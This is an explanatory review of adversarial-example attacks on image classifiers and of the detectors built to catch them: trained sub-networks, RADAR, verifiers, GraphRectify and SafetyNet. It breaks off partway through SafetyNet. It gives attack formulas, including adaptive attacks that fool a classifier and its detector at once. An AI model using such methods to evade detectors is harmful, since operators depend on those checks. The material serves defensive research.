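# Detecting adversarial examples in deep networks: detector sub-networks, activation patterns and prediction-consistency checks

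## Adversarial examples and the task of detecting them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave a well-known demonstration in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They started with a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, labelled correctly. When they shifted the pixel values by 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, GoogLeNet labelled the result a gibbon with high confidence, although the two pictures look the same to a person.

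Defences against adversarial examples either change the classifier so that it labels the altered input correctly or add a detector. A detector scores each input and rejects it when the score passes a threshold, so that the system does not act on a wrong label. Researchers have studied both approaches mostly on images.

### How an image classifier reaches a label

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers x, one per pixel (three per pixel in colour), each between 0 and 1. It passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of learned weights A, adds a vector of learned offsets b and then applies a simple non-linear function, most often the ReLU or rectified linear unit, which outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. Layer i therefore computes

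Fⁱ(x) = ReLU(Aⁱ · Fⁱ⁻¹(x) + bⁱ)

The last layer produces one raw score per class. These scores are called logits and written Z(x). Softmax converts them to probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The classifier's label C(x) is the class with the highest probability.

For any given image, each ReLU is either on (its input is positive) or off. The image's activation pattern is the list of which units are on and which are off. As long as no unit switches, the logits are a linear function of the pixels. The network is also differentiable almost everywhere, so training can compute the gradient of a loss J(x, y), which is large when the network gives the correct class y a low probability, and adjust the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction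 to change each pixel to increase the loss.

Most of the experiments use one of three image collections. MNIST holds 70,000 greyscale handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels, CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, and ImageNet holds full-size photographs in 1,000 classes.

### Norms and budgets

Suppose the classifier labels x correctly. An untargeted adversarial example is a nearby image x′ with any other label. A targeted one has a particular wrong label t that the attacker chose beforehand, which is harder to achieve. "Nearby" is a stand-in for "looks the same to a person", a condition that, as Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, observe, is hard to model or test. Researchers instead limit the difference between x and x′ in one of three norms:

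- L0 counts the pixels that changed, by however much.
- L2 is the ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squares of all the changes.
- L-infinity is the largest change to any single pixel value.

The choice of norm affects how an attack changes an image. When Xu and colleagues ran two versions of one attack on MNIST, the L0 version altered about 5% of the pixels, and the largest change averaged 0.996, almost the full range from black to white. The L-infinity version altered 49% of the pixels, and its largest change averaged 0.25. The L0 changes look like specks on the digit, and the L-infinity changes look like a faint grey haze. Carlini and Wagner (2016) concede in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that none of the three norms perfectly measures what people notice. They use all three because earlier work did.

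An attacker's budget, ε, is the largest change it may make to the input, measured in the stated norm, and the distortion is the size of the change it actually makes. Some attacks do as much damage as they can within a given budget, while others look for the smallest distortion that changes the predicted label.

### The standard attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step:

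x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

Each entry of the gradient ∇ₓJ gives how fast the loss changes as the corresponding pixel value increases. FGSM keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every pixel value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss.

The reasoning behind it starts from a linear model, which scores an input by the weighted sum w·x. Adding a change η to the input adds w·η to the score. If no pixel may change by more than ε, the score increases most when η = ε·sign(w). This increase equals ε·m·n, where n is the number of pixels and m is the average absolute value of the weights, so it grows with n even when ε is fixed. For a 784-pixel MNIST digit, with m = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the score increases by 7.84. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks share this weakness because they are built from units like the ReLU, which are used because near-linear functions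 are easy to train. In apparent support, a deep network on MNIST misclassified 89.4% of the attacked digits at ε = 0.25, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

Later evidence complicates the explanation. If a network were linear around an input, the original and attacked images would share one linear region, that is, one activation pattern. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they fall in different regions, with significantly more non-linearity along the FGSM direction than along a random one. However, Carlini and Wagner tracked the target class's logit along the straight line from each original image to its adversarial counterpart, for 1,000 test images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and found it close to linear (a correlation above 0.9). The two findings are compatible if the network's slope changes often along the line but only slightly each time. The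 first finding is more suggestive for detection because it means that an attack changes which units are active.

FGSM is nonetheless a weak attack on deep networks. In logistic regression, a linear two-class model, the gradient points the same way everywhere, so a single step does the most damage possible within the allowed change. Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM to raise the error of such a model, trained to tell 3s from 7s, from 1.6% to 99%. In a deep network, the gradient's direction changes as the image changes, so the best initial direction may be poor by the end of a long step. FGSM also changes nearly every pixel by the maximum allowed, even when a smaller change would fool the network. Carlini and Wagner point out that it was designed to be fast, not to find minimal changes. A detector may therefore perform well against FGSM because the attack is crude.

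Iterative attacks improve on a single gradient step by taking many small ones. The basic iterative method (BIM), from Alexey Kurakin and colleagues, moves each pixel by a small amount α along the sign of the gradient, clips the result to keep every pixel within ε of its original value, then recomputes the gradient and repeats. Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the version that Aleksander Madry and colleagues used, starts the same loop from a random point near the image.

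*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) searches for the nearest decision boundary instead of working within a fixed perturbation budget. For a linear two-class model f(x) = w·x + b, the shortest path to the boundary f = 0 is perpendicular to it, and the required change is −f(x)·w / ‖w‖². For a deep network, the algorithm replaces the model with its linear approximation at the current image, takes that step, and repeats until the label changes. With more than two classes, it computes the distance to each rival class's boundary and steps toward the closest. Finally, it enlarges the total change by 2% to push the image across the boundary.

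On a CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool's changes averaged 2.3% of the image's L2 length, against 12% for FGSM; on GoogLeNet the figures were 0.19% and 4.7%. The comparison somewhat favours DeepFool, because it minimises L2 distance and FGSM does not. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also found that on some datasets FGSM could not fool the classifier on every image, however large they made ε.

The strongest of the recurring attacks is that of Carlini and Wagner. In its L2 form it uses gradient descent to minimise

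‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · ℓ(x′), with ℓ(x′) = max(highest other logit − Zₜ(x′), −κ)

where t is the target class. The first term is the distortion. The loss ℓ is positive while some other class leads and falls as the target catches up. The floor −κ stops the search from gaining anything once the target leads by κ. With κ = 0 the result is only just misclassified; a larger κ buys a more confident error at the price of more distortion.

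The constant c sets the relative weight of the two terms. If it is too small, the search stays near the original and the label never changes, and if it is too large, the search moves toward the target and ignores distance. The attack therefore tries about 20 values by binary search and keeps the smallest that works. The loss uses logits because probabilities are nearly flat around a confidently classified image and then change steeply, which makes it hard for one value of c to work throughout the search. For one probability-based loss, Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of about 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example, so no single c could suit both. Logits vary far less. Across the seven losses they compared, the best produced adversarial examples about three times closer to the original than the worst.

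Xu and colleagues ran all four attacks on the same CIFAR-10 classifier with 100 images each, which puts their costs and benefits side by side:

| Attack | Goal | Success | Mean L-infinity distortion | Mean L2 distortion | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | untargeted | 85% | 0.016 | 0.863 | 0.02 |
| BIM | untargeted | 92% | 0.008 | 0.368 | 0.2 |
| DeepFool | untargeted | 98% | 0.028 | 0.235 | 0.4 |
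| Carlini-Wagner L2 | targeted | 100% | 0.034 | 0.288 | 10.4 |

BIM outperformed FGSM with half the distortion, measured in the L∞ norm that FGSM is designed for. The Carlini-Wagner attack needed slightly more L2 distortion than DeepFool, but it had to produce a prescribed class, and its average confidence was 98%, compared with 73% for DeepFool. On MNIST, the same Carlini-Wagner attack needed an L2 distortion of 2.9, ten times as much, which makes MNIST an easier test for defences.

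### Why researchers turned to detection

The first defences tried to classify adversarial examples correctly. Nicolas Papernot and colleagues proposed defensive distillation, in which a second network learns from the softened probabilities of a first one instead of the original labels. It appeared to cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, traced the improvement to inflated inputs to the softmax, which made the standard attack fail. They scaled those inputs back down, made two other minor changes to the attack, and got the network to misclassify 96.4% of MNIST images as the target class by altering 4.7% of the pixels on average. Their stronger attacks later that year succeeded on every image.

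Adversarial training, which adds attacked images with their correct labels to the training data, worked better but did not solve the problem. In Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments, it lowered the error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, but the network's average confidence in its remaining errors was still 81.4%. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) recounts that other researchers soon showed this apparent robustness relied on gradient masking, in which a defence looks strong because attacks cannot find a useful gradient. Madry and colleagues' version, which trains on PGD examples, made MNIST models considerably more robust, but Xu and colleagues judged its CIFAR-10 results inferior.

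In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) wrote that no defence had yet managed to classify adversarial examples correctly, and that this difficulty had led researchers to try detecting them instead. They counted ten detection schemes in seven papers from a period of about a year. Detection seems easier than correct classification because a detector only has to decide whether an input is adversarial and need not recover the right label.

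Flagging an adversarial input is also useful in itself. Xu and colleagues give the example of an autonomous drone that returns to base when it detects one. A classifier on a user's own device could raise an alert, and the operator of an online service could identify the client sending such inputs and block it. Blocking clients would help in fields like malware detection, where an attacker may need only one malicious file that passes as benign and can try as often as the service allows. If the detector also flags failed attempts, the operator may be able to block the attacker before one succeeds.

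The proposals of 2017 looked for the evidence in different places:

- A trained detector is a second network, or a branch of the classifier, that learns to separate benign from attacked inputs by seeing many of both.
- An activation-pattern detector examines which units inside the classifier an input switches on and rejects patterns unlike those of benign inputs.
- A prediction-consistency check compares the classifier's output on an input with its output on an altered copy, or the outputs of two versions of the model, and rejects the input if they disagree too much.

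In *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*, Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025) still list detector sub-networks and the activation-pattern system SafetyNet among the defences for image classification. They warn that each defence tends to work against particular attacks rather than all of them.

### What the attacker knows

A detection rate means little unless we know what the attacker knew. Carlini and Wagner distinguish three cases. An unaware attacker attacks the classifier without knowing that a detector exists. An informed attacker knows the classifier, the detector and the parameters of both. A partly informed attacker knows the type of detector and how the defender trained it, but does not have its trained parameters or the exact training data.

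The unaware attacker is the easiest to detect, so a detector that fails against this attacker will fail against the others too. The informed attacker has a harder problem, since x′ must both fool the classifier and keep the detector's score below its threshold. But the Carlini-Wagner objective is a sum, so the attacker can add a term that penalises detection and minimise the total. An attack designed against a particular defence in this way is called an adaptive attack. Its success depends heavily on whether the added term has usable gradients, so an adaptive attack may fail because the term was poorly chosen rather than because the detector is strong.

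The partly informed attacker relies on transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made on one model to fool another. This attacker trains a substitute model on similar data, attacks the substitute with full knowledge of it, and sends the results to the real target. Transfer works even between quite different models, though unevenly. Goodfellow and colleagues tested FGSM examples in both directions between an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network had an error rate of 19.6% on examples made on the ordinary network, while the ordinary network had an error rate of 40.9% on examples made on the adversarially trained one.

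An attacker who lacks access to the target model's parameters needs more distortion to fool it. In Carlini and Wagner's experiments on undefended MNIST classifiers, examples made on a model trained on one half of the data fooled a model trained on the other half 98% of the time, at a mean L2 distortion of 5.1, compared with 2.05 for a direct attack. The extra distortion makes the first model misclassify the examples with higher confidence (a larger κ), which makes them transfer better. A defender who keeps the detector's parameters secret can therefore expect to force the attacker to make larger changes, but has little reason to expect to stop the attack.

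### Measuring a detector

A detector's true positive rate, which many papers call the detection rate, is the share of adversarial inputs it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of benign inputs it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. Plotting one against the other over all thresholds gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under this curve (AUC) is the chance that the detector scores a random adversarial input above a random benign one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and an AUC of 1 means perfect separation.

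Carlini and Wagner warn that accuracy alone can mislead. On a test set that is half adversarial, a detector with 60% accuracy could be a useful one that catches a fifth of the attacks with no false alarms, or it could catch every attack but also reject 80% of the benign images. AUC can also mislead, though less severely, because it averages over thresholds that no operator would use. On CIFAR-10, the detector of Xu and colleagues had an AUC of 0.957, but it is more useful for an operator to know that, at the threshold they chose, it caught 84.5% of successful attacks with 4.9% false positives.

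Neither rate measures the share of attacks that succeed, meaning that the classifier gets the input wrong and the detector misses it. If an unaware attacker fools the classifier in 90% of attempts and the detector flags 85% of those, 13.5% of attempts succeed. Multiplying the two rates doesn't work for an informed attacker, who searches for inputs that fool the classifier and evade the detector at once, so the share must be measured by running that attack within a stated budget.

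The last difficulty is that attacks are rare. Test sets often hold as many adversarial images as benign ones, whereas real traffic, as Xu and colleagues note, is mostly benign. Take a detector close to theirs, with an 85% true positive rate and a 5% false positive rate, and suppose that one input in 1,000 is adversarial. Among 1,000 inputs it flags on average 0.85 adversarial ones and 5% of the 999 benign ones, which is about 50. The share of alarms that are real is

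0.85 / (0.85 + 49.95) ≈ 1.7%

A service that handles a million images a day would raise some 50,000 false alarms while catching 850 attacks. For half of the alarms to be real at the same detection rate, the false positive rate would have to fall from about 5% to about 0.085%. If one input in ten were adversarial, about 65% of the alarms would be real with the same detector.

Whether 1.7% is tolerable depends on what happens after an alarm. A user can easily take a photograph again, but a drone sent home 50 times for each real attack would be useless. An operator who counts flags per client is in a better position, since an attacker who searches by trial and error sends many suspicious inputs from one place. On CIFAR-10, the detector of Xu and colleagues flagged 22% of failed attacks, so 100 failed attempts would draw about 22 flags, compared with about five for 100 benign images. The 22%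 is a rough figure because, by the success rates they report, only about 27 of their 1,100 attacks failed, and they set aside half of the data to choose the threshold.

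## A detector sub-network trained on attacked images

In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) attached a small trained detector to one of the classifier's intermediate layers. The detector takes that layer's output and estimates the probability p that the image has been attacked.

The training procedure has four steps:

1. Train the classifier on ordinary images in the usual way.
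2. Attack every training image with one chosen method, and keep both versions. The result is a data set twice the original size, half benign and half attacked.
3. Freeze the classifier's weights.
4. Train the branch to minimise cross-entropy, a loss equal to −log p for an attacked image and −log(1 − p) for a benign one.

Because the classifier stays frozen, its labels for benign images do not change. The detector's cost to ordinary users comes entirely from false alarms.

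### The CIFAR-10 experiment

The CIFAR-10 classifier was a 32-layer residual network (ResNet), in which shortcut connections add the input of a block of a few layers to that block's output. It labelled 91.3% of the benign test images correctly. Metzen and colleagues attacked it with FGSM, DeepFool and BIM. They also wrote an L2 version of BIM that steps along the gradient and projects the result back to within L2 distance ε of the original image. The L-infinity budgets were small, from 1 to 4 levels on the 0–255 pixel scale.

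Metzen and colleagues then tried the detector at several depths. For FGSM and BIM it worked best at a middle layer, which they attribute to the features there being fairly abstract but still at the full resolution of the image. For DeepFool it worked best at the last position they tried, near the output, but they don't explain why. One plausible reason is that DeepFool stops just past the nearest decision boundary, so it changes the pixels very little. Its images would stand out instead because they lie between two classes, and the late layers represent this most clearly. FGSM and BIM spread small changes over the whole image, and a detector can detect these only while the features still have fine spatial detail.

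Detector accuracy was above 80% for every attack that cut the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and above 90% for attacks that cut it below 10%. A larger perturbation budget generally fooled the classifier more often and made the attack easier to detect. FGSM was the weakest attack at fooling the classifier while evading the detector, and DeepFool was the strongest.

These accuracies come from a balanced test set, with one attacked copy of each benign image, so an accuracy of 90% is consistent with a false positive rate anywhere from 0 to 20%, and an accuracy of 80% with one from 0 to 40%. Metzen and colleagues do not report the false positive rate separately. They also did not test the Carlini-Wagner attack. Carlini and Wagner later did, and their best re-trained version of the detector had a true positive rate of 81% and a false positive rate of 28%. Although its balanced accuracy (the average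 of the true positive rate and the share of benign images accepted) was 76.5%, a system that rejects more than a quarter of benign images would be hard to use.

### Budgets and attacks missing from the training data

A defender has to choose which attack to train the detector on, but an attacker can use a different one. On CIFAR-10, a detector trained on small perturbations worked reasonably well on larger ones, but a detector trained on large perturbations did poorly on small ones. Wiyatno and colleagues report the same weakness in a separate detector by Zhitao Gong and colleagues. These results suggest training the detector on the smallest perturbations that still fool the classifier.

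Detectors also transferred unevenly between attacks. Those trained on BIM detected FGSM images and did fairly well on DeepFool images. Those trained on FGSM did not reliably detect BIM images, and those trained on DeepFool did poorly on the other attacks.

Metzen and colleagues tested whether these results held for larger images and a different architecture, using ten random ImageNet classes and VGG16, an older convolutional network without shortcuts. They attached the detector after the fourth of VGG16's max-pooling layers, which shrink the feature maps. The detector's accuracy was at least 85% for every attack and budget except the L2 version of BIM at ε = 400, where it did no better than chance.

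A 224 × 224 colour image has about 150,000 pixel values, so an L2 distance of 400 amounts to a typical change of one level out of 255 per value. A detector trained on the same attack at ε = 1200 recognised the ε = 400 images with 78% accuracy, so those images contained a usable signal that the detector trained on them had failed to learn. This complicates the advice to train on small changes, since the smallest changes can also be the hardest to learn from.

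The accuracies for each pairing of training attack and test attack on the ten ImageNet classes were as follows:

| Test attack | Trained on FGSM | Trained on BIM, L-infinity | Trained on BIM, L2 | Trained on DeepFool, L2 | Trained on DeepFool, L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| BIM, L-infinity | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| BIM, L2 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
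| DeepFool, L2 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| DeepFool, L-infinity | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.91 |

The test set had only 500 images plus their attacked copies, so gaps of two or three points mean little. The larger gaps reverse part of the CIFAR-10 pattern. Here the detectors trained on DeepFool did well against every attack, scoring 81% to 89% on those they had not seen. But a detector trained on the L2 version of BIM scored 90% on that attack and only 61% on the L-infinity version, whereas detectors on CIFAR-10 had carried over well between the two norms. A defender could not have used the results on one data set to choose the best training attack for the other.

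### An attacker who also targets the detector

All of these attackers were unaware of the detector. Metzen and colleagues also built an informed one, which has the gradients of both networks and tries to increase

(1 − σ) · J_cls(x, y) + σ · J_det(x, 1)

J_cls is the classifier's loss for the correct class y, and J_det is the detector's loss for the answer "attacked". Raising J_cls makes the classifier wrong, and raising J_det lowers p. The weight σ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two.

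The attack is a modified BIM. At each step it moves every pixel value by

α · [(1 − σ) · sign(∇J_cls) + σ · sign(∇J_det)]

and then clips the result to the budget. Take α = 0.25, the value Metzen and colleagues used, and σ = 0.3. Where the two gradients have the same sign, the pixel moves by 0.25 · (0.7 + 0.3) = 0.25. Where the signs are opposed, it moves by 0.25 · (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.10, in the direction that hurts the classifier. With a budget of 1 level, the first pixel reaches its limit in four steps and the second in ten, if the signs stay the same.

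The formula takes the sign of each gradient before weighting it, so the gradients' relative sizes do not matter. For any σ below 0.5, the classifier's gradient determines whether a pixel's value rises or falls, and the detector's gradient affects only the size of each change.

Metzen and colleagues varied σ, the weight the attacker puts on fooling the detector, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 at a budget of 1 level. They counted only attacks that fooled the classifier, because an attacker with σ near 1 can evade the detector by leaving the image unchanged. At σ = 0.3 and 0.4, the detector's accuracy fell close to chance while the classifier's fell below 30%. The detector did better at other weights, so testing only one σ could have overstated its accuracy.

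Metzen and colleagues responded by training the detector against this attacker. They attacked the training images afresh in each small batch, rather than once in advance, modifying each image with probability 0.5 and drawing σ at random from the whole range. Because the attack changes as the detector improves, training might not converge, but they report that it converged stably. The resulting detector stayed above 70% accuracy at every σ.

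A balanced accuracy of 70% is modestly better than chance, but the miss rate and the false positive rate still average 30%. The test also used the same kind of attack as the training, with a perturbation budget of one level. An informed attacker with a larger budget would have more ways to fool both the classifier and the detector.

### Why detection works, according to its inventors

Metzen and colleagues base their explanation on an idea from Thomas Tanay and Lewis Griffin. Natural images lie on a thin, curved sheet (a manifold) within the space of all possible pixel values. If a decision boundary runs close to the sheet and almost parallel to it, a short step off the sheet crosses the boundary and produces an adversarial example. A detector could then learn to recognise images that lie slightly off the sheet in the direction of a nearby boundary. A small network can learn this from examples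 only if the directions of the attacks follow a regular pattern, and Metzen and colleagues take the high accuracies as evidence that they do.

Some of the results fit the idea that the detector recognises a direction. Images further along that direction should be easier to detect, and detectors trained on small perturbation budgets did work on larger ones. The 78% result on ImageNet also fits, since the larger steps would have made the same direction easier for the detector to learn.

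The transfer results fit this explanation less well. DeepFool is designed to move an image towards the nearest decision boundary, so its images should be the clearest cases of what the explanation describes, and a detector trained on them should recognise other attacks. It did on ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10, which suggests that the CIFAR-10 detector had learned something specific to how DeepFool changes images. FGSM leaves an obvious pattern of this kind because it shifts nearly every pixel by exactly the perturbation budget, and detectors trained on it performed poorly on BIM images.

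The results for the informed attacker are the hardest to reconcile with any strong form of the claim. A small adjustment to BIM was enough to find images that fooled the classifier and that the fixed detector classified as benign. The regularity was therefore a property of the attacks Metzen and colleagues had used, and there were adversarial examples close by without it. Their wording is compatible with this, since they limit the claim to the attacks they tested. They also say that transfer depends on whether different attacks choose consistently among the possible changes, and they suggest randomised attacks as a way to make detection harder.

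*On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* gives two possible reasons why the retrained detector was harder to fool. Retraining may have reduced the number of images that fool both networks, or it may have made the remaining ones irregular and hard for a gradient-based search to find. The first would be real protection, while the second is gradient masking. A score of 70% against one gradient attack isn't enough to determine which explanation is correct.

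### Training against a stronger informed attacker

Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024), in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, also trained a detector on attacked images, but used a larger detector and a stronger attack. Their method, RADAR, leaves the classifier unchanged and uses a separate full-size image network as the detector. They first trained the detector on examples from ordinary projected gradient descent (PGD), then for 20 more epochs (passes through the training data) on examples from orthogonal PGD. This attack targets whichever of the two networks it has not yet fooled, and removes the part of each step that would affect the other.

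The experiments covered six network architectures on CIFAR-10, the street-number dataset SVHN and 50 ImageNet classes, with an L-infinity budget of 16/255. Before the second stage, every detector had an AUC of 1.00 against PGD. Against the orthogonal attack, the average AUC was 0.13 on CIFAR-10 and about zero on the other two datasets. An AUC of zero is far worse than guessing, because it means the detector rated every attacked image as more benign than every benign one. After the second stage, the average AUC rose to 0.98 on CIFAR-10 and 0.99 on SVHN and ImageNet. With the threshold set for 5% false positives, the share of attacks on CIFAR-10 that fooled both networks fell from 84% to 1%.

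One of the paper's results casts doubt on these figures, though they look like a solution compared with the 70% of 2017. When Lapid and colleagues varied the budget, detection generally improved as the budget grew, and at some budgets the attack succeeded up to 17% of the time. An informed attacker should never do worse with a larger budget, because every image within a small budget is also within a larger one. If the success rate falls as the budget grows, the attack is missing adversarial examples within its budget.

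Lapid and colleagues also plotted the attacker's loss over time. Before the second stage, the loss dropped to zero within a few steps. Afterwards, it levelled off at values orders of magnitude higher. They interpret this plateau as robustness, but gradient masking would produce the same curve, and the odd effect of the budget makes masking a serious possibility. The low success rates at 16/255 are therefore best treated as a lower bound on what an informed attacker could achieve.

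### Signature-guided training of a verifier

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, changed what the second network learns. Metzen and colleagues' detector outputs only the probability of an attack. The new system's second network, the verifier, is itself a classifier. It starts as a copy of the original one, and its training teaches it to give attacked images their correct labels. At test time the original classifier picks a class, and the anomaly score is

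A(x) = 1 − (the verifier's probability for that class)

If the classifier predicts "dog" and the verifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.8. The system rejects the image when the score exceeds a threshold for that class, which is set to reject about 5% of benign images. The verifier is therefore a prediction-consistency check as well as a trained detector.

The "signatures" play a part only in training. For each class, Vashagh and Razavi-Far select up to 256 unit outputs from the late layers of the classifier, chosen because they best separate genuine members of the class from images attacked to look like members. The signature records the typical value and spread of each output on genuine images. To make a hard training example from an image x with true class y, they pick a wrong class r and run seven steps of PGD within 8/255 to find an image u that minimises

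ℓ(classifier(u), r) − ℓ(verifier(u), y) + 0.05 · G(u, r)

where ℓ is cross-entropy. The first term pulls the classifier toward r. The second, with its minus sign, pushes the verifier away from the true class. G measures how far the internal activations of u are from the signature of class r, so the last term makes the image resemble a genuine member of r inside the network as well. The verifier then trains on u with its correct label, and on benign images, for which a further term (distillation) keeps its probabilities close to the classifier's.

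For the adaptive test, Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked the classifier and verifier together and kept 1,000 images per run that were classified as the attacker's chosen class. They used PGD, APGD (a variant of PGD that sets its step size automatically), and a Carlini-Wagner-style attack with an L2 limit of 3.0. The results below are averages over three training runs. STL-10 is a ten-class photo dataset with larger images than CIFAR-10.

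| Data set | Attack | AUC | Detected at 5% false positives | Accepted by the deployed detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 0.79 | 39% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner L2 | 0.65 | 3% | 96% |
| SVHN | PGD | 0.81 | 42% | 57% |
| SVHN | Carlini-Wagner L2 | 0.72 | 2% | 95% |
| STL-10 | PGD | 0.80 | 47% | 51% |
| STL-10 | Carlini-Wagner L2 | 0.88 | 62% | 38% |

APGD gave almost the same figures as PGD, and so did a third attack that starts from the output of AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, and refines it with PGD against both networks. This agreement is weaker evidence that the results generalize than it seems, because all three attacks follow gradients of the same two networks within the same L-infinity budget.

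When Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked four older detectors directly, each let through at least 97% of the attacks on every data set. The verifier is much better, but it still accepts more than half of the successful L-infinity attacks. Since 96% to 100% of attempts reached the chosen class, an informed attacker on CIFAR-10 gets a specific wrong label past the whole system in at least 55% of attempts.

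Part of the reason is the verifier's limited accuracy. It classifies 85.7% of benign CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 93.4% for the classifier, so the two networks must disagree on at least 7.7% of benign images. The detector rejects only 5.5% of benign images, so it must accept some on which the networks disagree, and an attacker can exploit this.

The weak L2 results are hard to compare with the L-infinity results because the relative size of the two limits depends on image size. On a 32 × 32 colour image, changing every pixel value by 8/255 gives an L2 length of about 1.7, so the L2 limit of 3.0 allows much more change than the L-infinity attacks had. On a 96 × 96 image, the native size in STL-10, the same L-infinity change has a length of about 5.2, so the L2 limit is tighter. This may account for much of the better result on STL-10. Even so, training within an L-infinity budget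 gave almost no protection against the larger L2 changes on CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

In their most useful experiments, Vashagh and Razavi-Far removed one part at a time. Without training on detector-aware examples, the AUC on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.82 to 0.01 and 99.8% of attacks got through. Without the signatures, detection improved. Under PGD, the AUC on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.79 to 0.83, and the share of attacks accepted fell from 57% to 51%. The signatures' measured benefit was higher verifier accuracy on benign images. Nearly all of the protection came from training against an attacker who knows about the detector, a step Metzen and colleagues introduced in 2017.

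### Moving a detector to a new classifier

A detector that reads a classifier's internal layers works only with that classifier. If the operator upgrades to another network, the layers change size and meaning. In *GraphRectify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) moved a trained detector to a new network without adapting it, and its average AUC was 0.299, well below the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

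The detector takes the outputs of four layers, from shallow to deep, and compresses each into a list of 128 numbers, called a node. It links the nodes according to how similar they are, updates each node with information from the nodes it resembles, and feeds the result to a small network that outputs the probability that the image was attacked. The links depend on the image, so the detector can use the relations between layers as well as their outputs.

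To move it to a new classifier, the method freezes the part that processes the nodes and trains only what produces them. The old classifier keeps running alongside the new one. For each layer, a small network called a rectifier compares the new node v_new with the old network's node v_old for the same image and corrects it:

corrected node = v_new + 0.1 · tanh(R(v_new, v_old))

Tanh outputs lie between −1 and 1, so no entry can change by more than 0.1. The method requires an extra pass through the old classifier for every image.

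Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested GraphRectify on three transfers between classifiers, using CIFAR-10, STL-10 and SVHN and between 1% and 100% of the training data for the new classifier. The attacks were designed to fool the classifier and evade the detector at once, with perturbations of at most 8/255. GraphRectify's average AUC was 0.877, against 0.840 for a detector trained from scratch on the new classifier. Its advantage was largest in the transfer from a ResNet to MobileNetV2, a compact network from a different family (0.850 against 0.781). With 1% of the data, training from scratch was better (0.789 against 0.764). GraphRectify's accuracy at a fixed threshold of 0.5 was 70.8%.

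The comparison supports the claim that a detector's later stages can be worth keeping when the classifier changes. The absolute level of robustness is less convincing, because the attack weighted the classifier's loss and the detector's loss equally at every step and did not search for a better balance, even though the 2017 detector had failed badly at some weights and looked sound at others. The 100-step attack was also easier to detect than single-step FGSM (an AUC of 0.912 against 0.836), which suggests that the extra steps mainly made the classifier's errors worse.

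Some of GraphRectify's lead over the detector trained from scratch may also be gradient masking, because of its link to the old classifier. In the paper's description, gradients do not flow through the old network's nodes. If the attack code kept that restriction, the attacker's gradients would not reflect how changes to the image altered those nodes.

GraphRectify trains its detector only on PGD examples aimed at the classifier, not at the detector. RADAR's detectors were trained the same way before their second stage, and the orthogonal attack lowered their average AUC to 0.13 or less on every data set. The verifier without detector-aware training fell to 0.01. These systems differ in design, but GraphRectify's AUC of 0.877 more likely reflects a weak attack than a strong detector.

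## SafetyNet: comparing patterns of ReLU activation

Metzen and colleagues' detector is a differentiable network, so an attacker can follow its gradient as easily as the classifier's. In *SafetyNet*, Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth (2017) designed a detector with almost no gradient for the attacker to follow. The detector takes the unit outputs from a late layer of the classifier, reduces each to one of a few levels, and compares the resulting pattern with stored patterns from benign and attacked images.

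SafetyNet is based on the hypothesis that attacks work by producing activation patterns in late ReLU layers that natural images do not produce. The softmax layer learned its weights from patterns seen in training, so its output on other patterns is unreliable. If this is right, a detector trained on one attack should also catch others. The hypothesis would also help explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since an image that produces unusual patterns in one network would tend to produce them in another.

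*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* found that original and attacked images lie in different linear regions, but this only partly supports SafetyNet's approach. Two ordinary photographs of a dog also switch on different units. For detection to work, an attacked image's activation pattern has to differ from those of benign images in general, not just from the original's.

### Turning a layer into a code

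The detector handles each image in four steps:

1. Run the classifier and take the outputs of one late layer. On CIFAR-10 this was a late layer of a 32-layer ResNet, and on ImageNet it was fc7, the last hidden layer of VGG19.
2. Cut each output at one threshold, which gives a bit, or at three thresholds, which gives one of four levels. The list of results is the image's activation code.
3. Compare the code with stored codes and compute a score.
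4. Reject the image if the score falls on the adversarial side.

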